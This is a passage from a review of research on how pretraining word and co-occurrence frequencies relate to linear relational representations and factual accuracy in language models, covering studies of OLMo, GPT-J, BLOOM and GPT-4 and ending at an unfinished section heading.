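The causality score correlated more strongly with the average co-occurrence count of a relation's subjects and objects (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (r = 0.66) or the objects alone (r = 0.59). This would be expected if the model needs training text that states the fact itself, since a company can appear in many news articles that don't name its chief executive.

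Causality also correlated with the model's accuracy on prompts with five examples, at 0.74 in OLMo-7B. A relation's count therefore predicted its linearity slightly better than the model's accuracy did.

These figures are imprecise. If the 24 relations were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 would run from about 0.62 to 0.92, and the interval around 0.66 from about 0.35 to 0.84. The intervals overlap, so the data only weakly favour joint counts over the fame of the subject. The relations are also not independent. Seven of them involve countries, which are both common in text and easy to represent linearly, so removing them might change the correlation a good deal.

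Merullo and colleagues also tested eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's outside or the type of person who does a task, and the correlation fell to 0.42. They suggest that co-occurrence counts may be a worse proxy for how often text expresses these relations. A text can explain what historians do without containing the string "researching history", whereas a text that says a coconut is brown probably contains both words. A weaker link between frequency and linearity would also lower the correlation, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

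### The threshold

For each model, Merullo and colleagues looked for the average co-occurrence count above which the mean causality score exceeds 0.9, a level they treat as nearly perfect linearity.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | Documents in the finished corpus | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | Training sequences | 1,998 |
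| OLMo-1B | Training sequences | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract reverses the thresholds in this table, giving "1k and 2k times, respectively" for OLMo-7B and GPT-J. The table lists exact values beside the model names, and Merullo, Smith and colleagues' (2025) conference poster repeats it, so the threshold is about 2,000 for OLMo-7B and about 1,100 for GPT-J. An earlier abstract of the same work, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, gives "1-2k" for both models.

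Merullo and colleagues also claim that the threshold holds at every stage of pretraining. For example, a relation whose pairs appear together 2,500 times on average in the first 41 billion tokens would pass OLMo-7B's threshold by the first checkpoint, while one whose pairs appear together 125 times would, at a steady pace, pass it after about 655 billion tokens. In the OLMo models, relations with high counts already had good LREs at the first checkpoint. If linear structure came from long training in general, frequent and rare relations should instead become linear at around the same time. The pairs in the star relation appeared together about 21 times in the whole dataset, and at that pace OLMo-7B would need roughly 95 times as much data to reach the threshold.

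The evidence for this claim is indirect because a relation's count rises during training along with the number of tokens the model has seen. Tracking one relation therefore cannot reveal which of them matters. The argument depends on comparing different relations that have the same count at different stages of training, and those relations also differ in other ways. GPT-J provides no evidence on this question because the researchers tested only the finished model.

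Counting error is unlikely to explain why the threshold is so high. At 1,998 co-occurrences the error is only about 2%, and linear analogies in simulations by Korchinski and colleagues persisted despite errors many times larger. If transformers tolerate noise as well as word vectors do, the remaining possible explanations are that the loss gives extra weight to common pairs and that training stops before the model learns the weaker patterns.

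Merullo and colleagues write that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, so some relations below it are linear too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) omits this qualification when it reports that LREs tend to emerge at high co-occurrence frequency and fail to emerge at low frequency.

The exact numbers also depend on the cut-off, since 0.8 instead of 0.9 would give different counts, and with 24 relations they depend on which ones happen to lie near the cut-off. The OLMo-1B threshold is 2.2 times that of OLMo-7B, which suggests that larger models need less exposure. Merullo and colleagues raise this possibility but say that three models are too few to support it. GPT-J differs from the OLMo models in size, in training data, and in how the researchers counted co-occurrences.

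The threshold applies to the average co-occurrence count of a relation's pairs, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular fact will fit a linear map once it appears 2,000 times in the data. Word counts are very uneven, and the average can be far from the count of almost every pair. For example, if one pair in a relation co-occurs 20,000 times and the other nine co-occur 10 times each, the mean is 2,009, just above OLMo-7B's threshold.

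### Where accuracy and linearity come apart

In the final OLMo-7B model, the causality score and five-example accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average. Some relations depart from this pattern.

OLMo-7B is 84% accurate on star constellations, but the causality score for that relation is only 44%. Only one other of the 24 relations, product to company, has a similarly large gap, and both are rare in the data. The model must recall these facts in some way that one affine map per relation does not capture well. Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so, but they mention work by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who found that recurrent neural networks sometimes learn non-linear solutions rather than linear ones.

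The star relation is a poor test of the frequency account, however. Many stars have more than one name, so a star and its constellation probably appeared together in OLMo-7B's training data more often than the 21 times counted.

The relation from a food to its country of origin showed the opposite gap, with a causality score of 65% and an accuracy of only 42% at one point in training. Accuracy later caught up. A linear map can thus form before the model answers reliably, which fits the finding that LREs fitted on wrong answers work about as well as others. This also suggests that linearity is not simply a by-product of high accuracy, even though the two usually rise together.

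### Predicting word counts from a model

If linearity depends on frequency, one should be able to estimate from a model how often a term appeared in its training data. For example, an outsider might want to know whether an open-weights model's private training data included much Java code.

Merullo and colleagues trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees (100 in this case), to estimate either how often an object such as "The Beatles" occurs or how often a pair such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles" occurs together. One version used only the language model's behaviour, measured by the log probability it gave to the correct answer and its average accuracy over five trials. The other version also used measures of the LRE. They tested each forest on relations left out of its training data, and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within a factor of ten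 of the true count.

For objects in OLMo-7B, the version with LRE measures was accurate about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points better than the version without them. The average error in the natural logarithm of the count was 2.1 with the LRE measures and 4.2 without, so predictions were typically off by factors of about 8 and 67, respectively. For pairs, the LRE measures gave only a small gain, reducing the average error from 2.3 to 1.9, and the accuracy was within one standard deviation of that from always guessing the mean.

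To find out which measure mattered most, Merullo and colleagues shuffled the values of one measure at a time among the examples and recorded how much accuracy fell. Shuffling "hard causality", the share of edits that make the intended answer the model's top prediction, lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while shuffling the faithfulness measures lowered it by about 5. A "soft" version of causality does not require the intended answer to come first, and it correlated with hard causality at only 0.58 across examples in OLMo-7B. A co-occurrence count high enough for a soft score above 0.9 may therefore not be high enough for a hard score above 0.9.

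The more demanding test fitted the forest on one model and applied it to another, after correcting for the total number of tokens each was trained on. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten.

| Quantity predicted | Fitted on → tested on | With LRE measures | Behaviour only | Always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | OLMo-7B → GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
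| Object count | GPT-J → OLMo-7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Pair count | OLMo-7B → GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Pair count | GPT-J → OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Merullo and colleagues report margins of 0.07 to 0.17. Only the first row shows a clear advantage for the LRE measures. In the other direction, a forest fitted on GPT-J predicted object counts in OLMo's data only slightly better than guessing the mean. Pair counts look easier to predict in the table because they cluster around their average, so a constant guess is often within a factor of ten. On pairs in OLMo-7B's data, the LRE measures beat that guess by one percentage point.

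Some individual predictions were fairly close. The forest, fitted on OLMo-7B and applied to GPT-J, estimated that "Caroline Bright" occurs 59 times in the Pile, where the true count is 48. Merullo and colleagues' poster shows three examples that are off by less than a factor of three, including an estimate of 575 for Jensen Huang, against a true count of 1,603.

Other predictions were far off. The forest estimated that "Boötes" occurs 974,550 times when given Arcturus as the subject, which is 346 times the true count. For the person-to-mother relation, it estimated that "Princess Diana" occurs 5,826 times when the subject was Prince William and 131 times when the subject was Prince Harry. The true count is 27,094, so the second estimate is too low by a factor of 207. The two estimates differ by a factor of 44, even though they are for the same name in the same corpus.

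Predictions worked best for relations similar to those in the training set, especially relations about countries. The forest may therefore succeed partly by recognising kinds of relations whose answers tend to be common, rather than by estimating how frequent each answer is. Holding out whole relations reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a forest trained on countries' capitals and currencies has been trained on facts much like those about their languages. The Pile and OLMo's corpus are also both large, mostly English collections in which the same names tend to be common. A model trained on a very different mix of text would be a harder test, and outsiders would most want the method to work on such a model.

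The earlier abstract calls the signal "weak but significant" and says the regression predicts counts "noisily". This fits the table above better than the published abstract, which describes the error as low. Merullo and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the method without other information, and suggest combining it with other ways of inferring training data.

### Whether frequency is the cause

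Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal claims because pretraining more models on altered data would be too expensive. They make two kinds of comparison, each with a confound. Comparing relations within one checkpoint holds the amount of training constant, but relations differ in much besides frequency. For example, relations whose answers are countries have few possible answers, with short, familiar names, while relations whose answers are chief executives have hundreds. Following one relation through training holds those properties constant, but the model improves in other ways as the count rises. Both comparisons link frequency to linear representations, which makes frequency more plausible as a cause but does not prove it.

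The word-vector theories raise the most direct alternative explanation, that joint counts may only be a proxy for the number of related words that vary with the same attribute. Merullo and colleagues did not measure that number.

Ambiguous names are another possible cause, especially for rare subjects. Rohweder and colleagues examined the same dataset in OLMo 3 7B. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the strongest association they found for him was a fragment of "whistleblower", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the associations seemed to belong to a rabbi named Henry Sobel. If a model confuses a little-known person with a better-known namesake, an LRE will fail on that person because the hidden state represents someone else. Rare subjects would then score lower because of their names, even if the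 model could represent the relation linearly.

The dataset also adds noise because its relations range from 19 to 994 rows. One wrong answer changes the smallest relation's score by about five percentage points and the largest's by about 0.1. Scoring by the first token distorts some relations too. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 have names that begin with "University", and Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always outputs this word would match the model on more than half of them. When Rohweder and colleagues re-tested the correlation with co-occurrence using faithfulness instead of causality, it was weaker than 0.82.

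A low causality score also may not mean that a relation lacks linear structure. An LRE is estimated from the slopes of the network at eight examples, a method that *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) calls crude. Using trained probes instead, the paper found that linearity varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation, so a threshold measured with one wording may not hold for another. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps on 80% of the subjects in each relation and tested them on the rest. The maps predicted the fixed output vectors of the answers much better than chance, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding of those vectors. The paper attributes the difference to its larger number of examples and a different training objective. If rare relations need more than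 eight examples before a linear map can be detected, part of the frequency effect would come from the measurement method.

Plain string counts may also be a rough measure of a model's exposure to a fact. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the way a text presents a fact has minimal impact on whether an LRE forms, partly because the correlation with plain counts is so strong. *LMEnt* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It released a pretraining corpus with every mention of an entity marked, including mentions that do not use the full name, and 12 models of up to one billion parameters trained on it. Both co-occurrence and the form of the mention affected how the models acquired knowledge during training. *LMEnt* studied knowledge rather than linearity, so its results do not directly contradict the speculation.

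In their abstract, Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers could improve a model by changing its training data until terms meet a frequency threshold. How well this would work depends on which explanation is right. If joint counts cause linearity, adding 2,000 documents that repeat each star's constellation should make that relation linear. If linearity depends on the number of related words, the repetition would do little, and developers would need varied text about the constellations, such as their myths, their neighbours and the seasons when they are visible. Correlations across finished models or their checkpoints cannot distinguish these two predictions.

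## Re-tests with other measures: what else predicts linearity

The correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence counts and linearity comes from one study, which scored linearity by causality. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison in OLMo 3 7B, scoring linearity by faithfulness instead, and found a correlation of 0.46. They also found a better predictor that uses no information about the relation.

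### Word counts in OLMo 3 7B

Rohweder and colleagues used the 28 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset that have named entities, such as people, countries and stars, as subjects. They counted the documents in OLMo 3's published training data that contain each subject, each object, or both. They then averaged the counts for each relation and correlated the averages with faithfulness across relations, using Spearman's ρ, which compares ranks instead of values.

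| Average over a relation's pairs | ρ with faithfulness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the subject | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Documents with the object | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| Documents with both | 0.46 | 0.015 |
| Share of the subject's documents that contain the object | 0.45 | 0.017 |
| Share of the object's documents that contain the subject | −0.41 | 0.028 |

The joint count still predicts linearity, but the object count predicts it better and the subject count hardly predicts it. Merullo and colleagues found that the joint count was the strongest predictor and the object count the weakest.

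These estimates are rough. If the 28 relations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the joint count would run from about 0.09 to 0.71. Rohweder and colleagues also tried ten frequency measures without correcting the p-values for multiple comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction, the object count would remain significant but the joint count would not.

### Why 0.46 and 0.82 differ

The two studies made different choices at almost every step:

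| | Merullo and colleagues | Rohweder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B | OLMo 3 7B |
| Linearity score | Causality | Faithfulness |
| Unit of co-occurrence | Training sequence | Document |
| Correlation | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
| Relations | 24 factual relations | 28 relations with named-entity subjects |
| Choice of layer | Best causality | Best faithfulness among six layers |
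| Result | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Whether co-occurrences are counted by document or by sequence probably matters least, since the two counts correlate at 0.99 in OLMo's earlier data. The choice of linearity score could matter much more. In GPT-J, causality and faithfulness correlate at 0.84. If the same held in the OLMo models, and counts were related to faithfulness only through causality, counts that correlate at 0.82 with causality would correlate at about 0.69 (0.82 × 0.84) with faithfulness. This would explain about a third of the gap.

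The type of correlation may explain more. Merullo and colleagues found that causality scores are consistently high above a frequency threshold. The order of relations within that high group is mostly noise, which lowers Spearman's ρ. It affects Pearson's r less, because r mainly reflects the large difference between the high and low groups. Merullo and colleagues don't state whether they took logarithms of the counts first, which would also affect r.

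The two studies also use different relations. Rohweder and colleagues kept the landmark-to-continent relation, which Merullo and colleagues dropped, and included three relations that start from a first name, such as name to religion. These three record associations rather than facts about a person, and two of them have a faithfulness of 0.97. The food-to-country relation is in the earlier study but not the later one.

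Both studies used the layer where their own score was best, so neither choice is neutral. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and the scaling factor β using the same subjects they scored, which makes their faithfulness values somewhat optimistic.

The gap shows that 0.82 is not a general measure of how strongly frequency and linearity are linked. At a correlation of 0.82, counts account for about 67% of the variance in the linearity score, whereas 0.46 corresponds to about 21% of the variance in ranks. The gap does not show that frequency matters less in newer models or that the earlier figure was wrong. Testing either claim would require changing one choice at a time, for example by measuring causality in OLMo 3 7B.

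### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues suspected that linearity depends on what a model associates with a subject before anyone asks a question about it. They measured these associations with a method they call the entity lens. For Russia, it works as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Russia is known for" and record the hidden state of "Russia" at a layer about halfway through the network.
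2. Do the same for eight reference countries, and compute the Jacobian at each one, as for an LRE.
3. Subtract each reference country's hidden state from Russia's, multiply the difference by that country's Jacobian, and average the results.
4. Convert the average into a ranking of every token in the model's vocabulary.

Subtracting countries such as Spain and Italy removes what they share with Russia, such as "Europe", and leaves associations such as "vodka" and "Kremlin".

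To score a relation, the researchers asked the model the actual question, such as the capital of each country, and found where its answer fell in the ranking. The median rank was about 7th for capitals, 3,200th for constellations and 32,000th for chief executives. Relations with better ranks tended to have more faithful LREs (ρ = 0.74). The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out any one type of subject, such as people.

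Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is more linear the more readily the subject evokes its answer. They checked this without the lens by letting the model write freely about each subject. The country appeared in 96% of the texts about cities, while the mother's name appeared in 10% of the texts about people. Over the 14 relations they could test this way, the frequency of such mentions correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the correct answer in its top five.

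The researchers also split each LRE into a constant and a term that depends on the subject. On 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the LRE for capitals got 12 right. It still got 12 right when the researchers replaced its subject term with the one from the LRE for largest cities, but the constant alone got none right. The constant therefore seems to determine the kind of answer, while the subject term seems to encode many facts about the country at once. A version of the lens without the subtraction could also replace the subject term, but with it the LRE got only 7 capitals right.

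### Whether the lens replaces frequency

The lens predicts linearity better than word counts do, but frequency could still matter. A model may associate Russia with Moscow because the two names often appear together in its training data. Frequency would then affect linearity through the associations that the lens measures. Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the number of subjects per answer and for the probability the model generally assigns to each answer token, but not for how often subject and answer appear together in the corpus.

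Their test on 22 countries is weak evidence that frequency matters even within a relation. The model itself knew all 22 capitals. The LRE got 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset right, but only 5 of the 13 countries the researchers had added, which are rarer in text. Its errors included naming Paris as the capital of both Ivory Coast and Morocco. Both groups involve the same relation, so differences between relations cannot explain the gap. But the sample is too small to be conclusive, since a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

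The lens is also sensitive to technical choices. Two relations about presidents had years as answers, and their LREs at first scored a perfect 1.0 because the first token of every answer was a space. Correcting this was justified, but it raised the lens's correlation from 0.42 to 0.74 by changing only 2 of the 28 relations.

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on six other models. The table compares the lens with the logit lens, an older method that converts the subject's hidden state into a ranking of tokens without using a Jacobian.

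| Model | Entity lens | Entity lens without subtraction | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The entity lens correlates with faithfulness in all seven models, but most weakly in GPT-J. The logit lens correlates more strongly than the entity lens in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J. Results also depend on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 after the researchers added a line break before it to correct unusually large hidden states at the first position. Other wordings gave values between 0.24 and 0.73.

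The lens is much less informative about individual facts. Within a relation, the lens's and the LRE's rankings of answers had a median correlation of 0.24, and for the universities people attended it was −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens. In 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the answers share their first token with another answer; for mothers' names, the figure is 61%. They recommend scoring complete answers in future datasets and checking which entity each model associates with a name.

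### The number of possible answers

Some relations are easier to approximate because many subjects share the same answer. Rohweder and colleagues measured this by the average number of subjects per distinct answer, which ranges from 1 for chief executives to 189 for the continents of landmarks. This average correlated weakly with faithfulness (ρ = 0.36, p = 0.06) and almost not at all with the lens score. When they controlled for it, the lens score's correlation with faithfulness rose slightly, to 0.76.

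The number of possible answers mattered most when it was very small or very large. An LRE for the gender of a first name has only two possible answers, and its faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than predicted from the lens. The LRE for fathers was 38 points lower than predicted, and those for mothers and chief executives were also far below their predictions. The lens may rank a father's name fairly high, but the LRE must still pick it out from hundreds of other names.

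Subjects per answer is an imperfect measure of how many answers are possible. The country-to-capital and company-to-CEO relations both have about one subject per answer in this dataset, because each country has its own capital and nearly every company has its own chief executive. But there are far fewer possible capitals than chief executives, and the LRE for capitals is far more faithful.

The opposite case, where one subject has several correct answers, causes a different problem. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, studied 40 relations between words in three models, two of which are transformers. For each relation, they looked for a matrix that maps the combined vector of every related pair to zero and keeps every unrelated pair away from zero. The average error was zero for relations between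 forms of a word, such as singular and plural, 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations, and 0.81 to 0.92 for relations of meaning, such as part and whole.

The method itself explains much of this difference. Suppose banana–yellow, banana–green and broccoli–green are related pairs, but broccoli–yellow is not. The vector for broccoli–yellow equals the vector for broccoli–green plus banana–yellow minus banana–green. Any matrix that maps the three related pairs to zero must therefore map the unrelated pair to zero too, whatever the word vectors are. One-to-one relations have no such conflict, and when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, even random vectors would normally give an error of zero. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues fitted the matrix and computed the error on the same pairs, using about 100 to 200 pairs per relation between word forms and vectors with 300 or more dimensions. Their zeros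 are therefore weak evidence that models learned these relations linearly.

They also found that Hindi and Malayalam were more linearly tied to India than English was, although English is far more common in text. They attribute this to English being associated with many countries. This fits the view that an association's exclusivity matters as well as its frequency. But by counts in OLMo 3's data, relations whose answers appear mostly alongside their subjects tended to be less linear, which suggests that the view doesn't hold for facts in general.

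### Linearity depends on how researchers look for it

Valer and colleagues replaced the Jacobian with a trained probe. From a sentence's hidden state alone, the probe predicts the probability the model would give each possible answer to a question about the sentence. They tested four properties of sentences: language, tense, subjectivity, and truth. They trained the probe on thousands of sentences, whereas an LRE typically uses a handful.

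In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probe matched the model's own answers well for tense and truth, with F1 scores above 0.9 (1 is a perfect match). The LRE did comparably well only for truth. Part of this gap may come from wording, since the two methods used different prompts, but the gap still supports the concern that LREs miss some linear structure.

For language, the probe's F1 score was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. Valer and colleagues note that Gemma trained mostly on English, which would be consistent with an effect of frequency. But Gemma is also much smaller, and it often misidentified the language when asked directly. Neither developer has released its training data, so outsiders cannot test the frequency explanation by counting how often each language appears.

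The best layer also depended on the property. The probe already recovered language and tense well in early layers, while its scores for truth and subjectivity peaked in the middle layers. Changing the answer options for truth, for example from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid", made little difference in Llama but changed Gemma's scores substantially.

### Linear relations and invented answers

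Linearity also predicts hallucination when models have no knowledge to draw on. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*) made up 200 subjects, such as a company called Dalete Systems or a star called Bolo-03459, for each of 15 relations. They then asked four chat models questions about these subjects, such as who runs the company. The only correct response was to decline to answer, so they counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

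The models invented answers more often for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one model placed an invented star in Scorpius. Lu and colleagues propose that a linear relation gives the model a general method for producing a plausible answer about any subject, including one that does not exist. Without such a method, the model may be more likely to notice that it does not know. They did not intervene on the models' activations, so this mechanism remains a hypothesis.

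They measured linearity in another way, by fitting an affine map on 75% of each relation's real pairs and checking how much closer in angle it brought the remaining subjects to their answers. The star relation scored 0.92 and landmark to country scored 0.94, yet in OLMo 3 7B the LREs for these relations had faithfulness scores of 0.47 and 0.80 respectively. This may be because a map can get a good angle by sending every star towards the general region of constellation names without finding the right one. That would also fit the hypothesis, since a model with such a map would give an answer of the right type but not necessarily the correct one. Across all 28 relations, however, this measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90.

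Lu and colleagues could not count how often each relation appears in the models' training data, and they list this frequency as a possible confound. Frequent relations may be more linear, and models may also have seen many similar questions about them and learned to answer confidently. The number of possible answers is another confound, because a model can guess a continent more easily than a chief executive. Simple statistics about the answers did not account for the whole effect, but the controls do not fully separate the two explanations.

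### Counting entities instead of names

Part of the disagreement over frequency may come from the counts themselves, since a search for exact names misses texts that call the Buffalo Bills "the team" or "the Bills". *LMEnt* allows a more precise count because it marks mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia. In samples the researchers checked, over 97% of the retrieved passages were about the right entity. Adding known aliases to a simple text search to catch missed names lowered its precision to as little as 27%, because an alias like "Buffalo" also matches a city and an animal.

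With these counts, the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted the models' accuracy on factual questions better than counts of either entity alone or Wikipedia page views did. This agrees with the ordering that Merullo and colleagues found for linearity, but not with the ordering in OLMo 3. The comparison is indirect because *LMEnt* measured accuracy, not linearity. Fitting LREs to its models would show whether better counts strengthen the link between co-occurrence and linearity.

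The *LMEnt* models also show that seeing a fact more often does not always lead a model to know it. During training, the largest model learned some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together ten times or fewer, and forgot some that had appeared together more than 1,000 times. Among the most frequent facts, the model did better when the text named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions.

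Frequent facts were also harder to override in the prompt. When told that the capital of France is Rome, for example, and then asked for the capital, the model was less likely to accept the change if the subject and the original answer had often appeared together in the pretraining data. Merullo and colleagues found the opposite pattern for edits made through an LRE, which succeeded more often for relations with high counts. These results are compatible because an LRE edit changes the subject's hidden state directly, while a false statement in the prompt must compete with what that state already encodes.

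## Behavioural evidence: what language models know about rare facts

Several years before Merullo and colleagues compared word counts with linear maps, other researchers tested whether a model answers a question correctly more often when the question's words appear more often in its training text. In nearly every test since 2022, it does. Accuracy is easier to measure than linearity, and researchers can measure it in models whose activations they cannot inspect, but they learn less from it about how a model represents a fact.

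### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Arithmetic is a good test of frequency effects because a model that has learned to multiply should do as well on 23 as on 24, however often each number appears in its training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number of fewer than seven digits appears in the Pile. They then put questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" to GPT-J and two smaller models trained on the same corpus. Their "performance gap" is the accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

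With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and the accuracy gap between questions with common and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. The gap grew to 90 points when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number and the correct answer occurred within five words of each other. On addition, GPT-J got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. It also showed large gaps when converting most units of time, such as years to months. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J did this almost perfectly and the gap disappeared.

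Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, but this cannot fully explain the accuracy gap, because accuracy on 23 and on 24 differed by more than 20 points. The rarer numbers still occurred millions of times in the Pile, but GPT-J may have lacked exposure to them next to their products, which would explain why the gap was widest for pairs.

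### Questions about little-known people and places

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied facts rather than numbers. They used software to link mentions of people, places and other entities in five corpora, 2.1 terabytes in all, to entries in a knowledge base. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence as relevant. They read 300 such documents for a set of trivia questions. One third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some related information, and the remaining 40% or so were not relevant.

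The accuracy of BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models, rose steeply with the number of relevant documents, meaning pretraining documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity. The largest model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy also rose with counts of either entity alone, but not among pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that the single counts matter mainly because common entities appear together more often. People who could read a background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

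Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built a dataset called PopQA to better cover facts about little-known subjects. They sampled 16 kinds of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a film or what city someone was born in. They measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They tested ten models, and the best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly. The correlation between popularity and correct answers was roughly 0.4 for that model and 0.1 for one of the smallest. The additional facts that larger models had learned were mostly about popular subjects.

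The two papers disagree about how much a larger model helps with rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scale does little for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues called scale highly beneficial, because BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98). But at that rate, BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, about six million times as many as its largest version has. Kandpal and colleagues give a figure of 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy in their introduction, and note that the estimate varies between models and datasets.

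Neither figure is a good forecast. The line extends almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the data and describes larger models trained on the same corpus. All the models in both papers date from 2022 or earlier, and developers have since changed much besides model size.

Models answer questions about rare facts better when they are given the relevant text. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy became highest on the rare questions, as it was for people. In PopQA, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool beat GPT-3 on the least popular questions. But on 10% of all the questions, GPT-3 answered correctly without a retrieved passage and incorrectly with one, and in those cases the passage seldom contained the answer.

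### Removing the relevant documents

These correlations could have other causes, so Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of relevant document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest.

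On questions that originally had many relevant documents in C4, the model trained after the deletions was much less accurate than the model trained on the full dataset. On questions that originally had few, both models did badly and the difference was small. This is the strongest behavioural evidence that the documents themselves cause the accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the model trained after them ran for 30% fewer steps. The comparison therefore includes only questions whose documents were deleted, but the reduced training could still account for part of the drop.

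The result need not conflict with the word-vector experiments in which deleting joint counts hardly changed the linear structure, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Word vectors keep a direction for gender after the deletion because thousands of other words define it, but a fact about one subject has no such support. If a corpus lost every document that mentions both France and Paris, a model trained on it could plausibly still learn an accurate linear map from countries to capitals but get the capital of France wrong. Kandpal and colleagues did not measure linearity, so they could not have detected this.

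### Common tasks and common answers

Frequency also affects tasks that require no stored facts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure solves. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 on internet forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in C4, and under 3% for each of the other 22. It decoded 82% at a shift of 1 but only 2% at a shift of 2.

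| Common task | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare counterpart | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Sorting numbers is a useful control because C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so backward sorting is not hard in itself.

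McCoy and colleagues also varied the answer while keeping the task the same. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the original was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a scrambled one. Its mistakes tended towards more likely text. For example, it decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". The explanation starts from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) · P(answer)

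A model that is certain of the answer does not rely on how common that answer is in general, but an unsure model will lean towards common answers. Suppose an obscure musician plays the bassoon, and what the model has learned about them favours "bassoon" over "guitar" by 4 to 1, but "guitar" is 20 times as common an answer. The model will then rate "guitar" five times as probable as "bassoon". Its accuracy on this question will be zero, even though its activations may hold information about the bassoon.

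These results come from June 2023 versions of the models, which answered without reasoning step by step. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder than common ones, and they expected better prompts to raise accuracy. Their absolute figures are a poor guide to how current systems perform.

### Facts that occur exactly once

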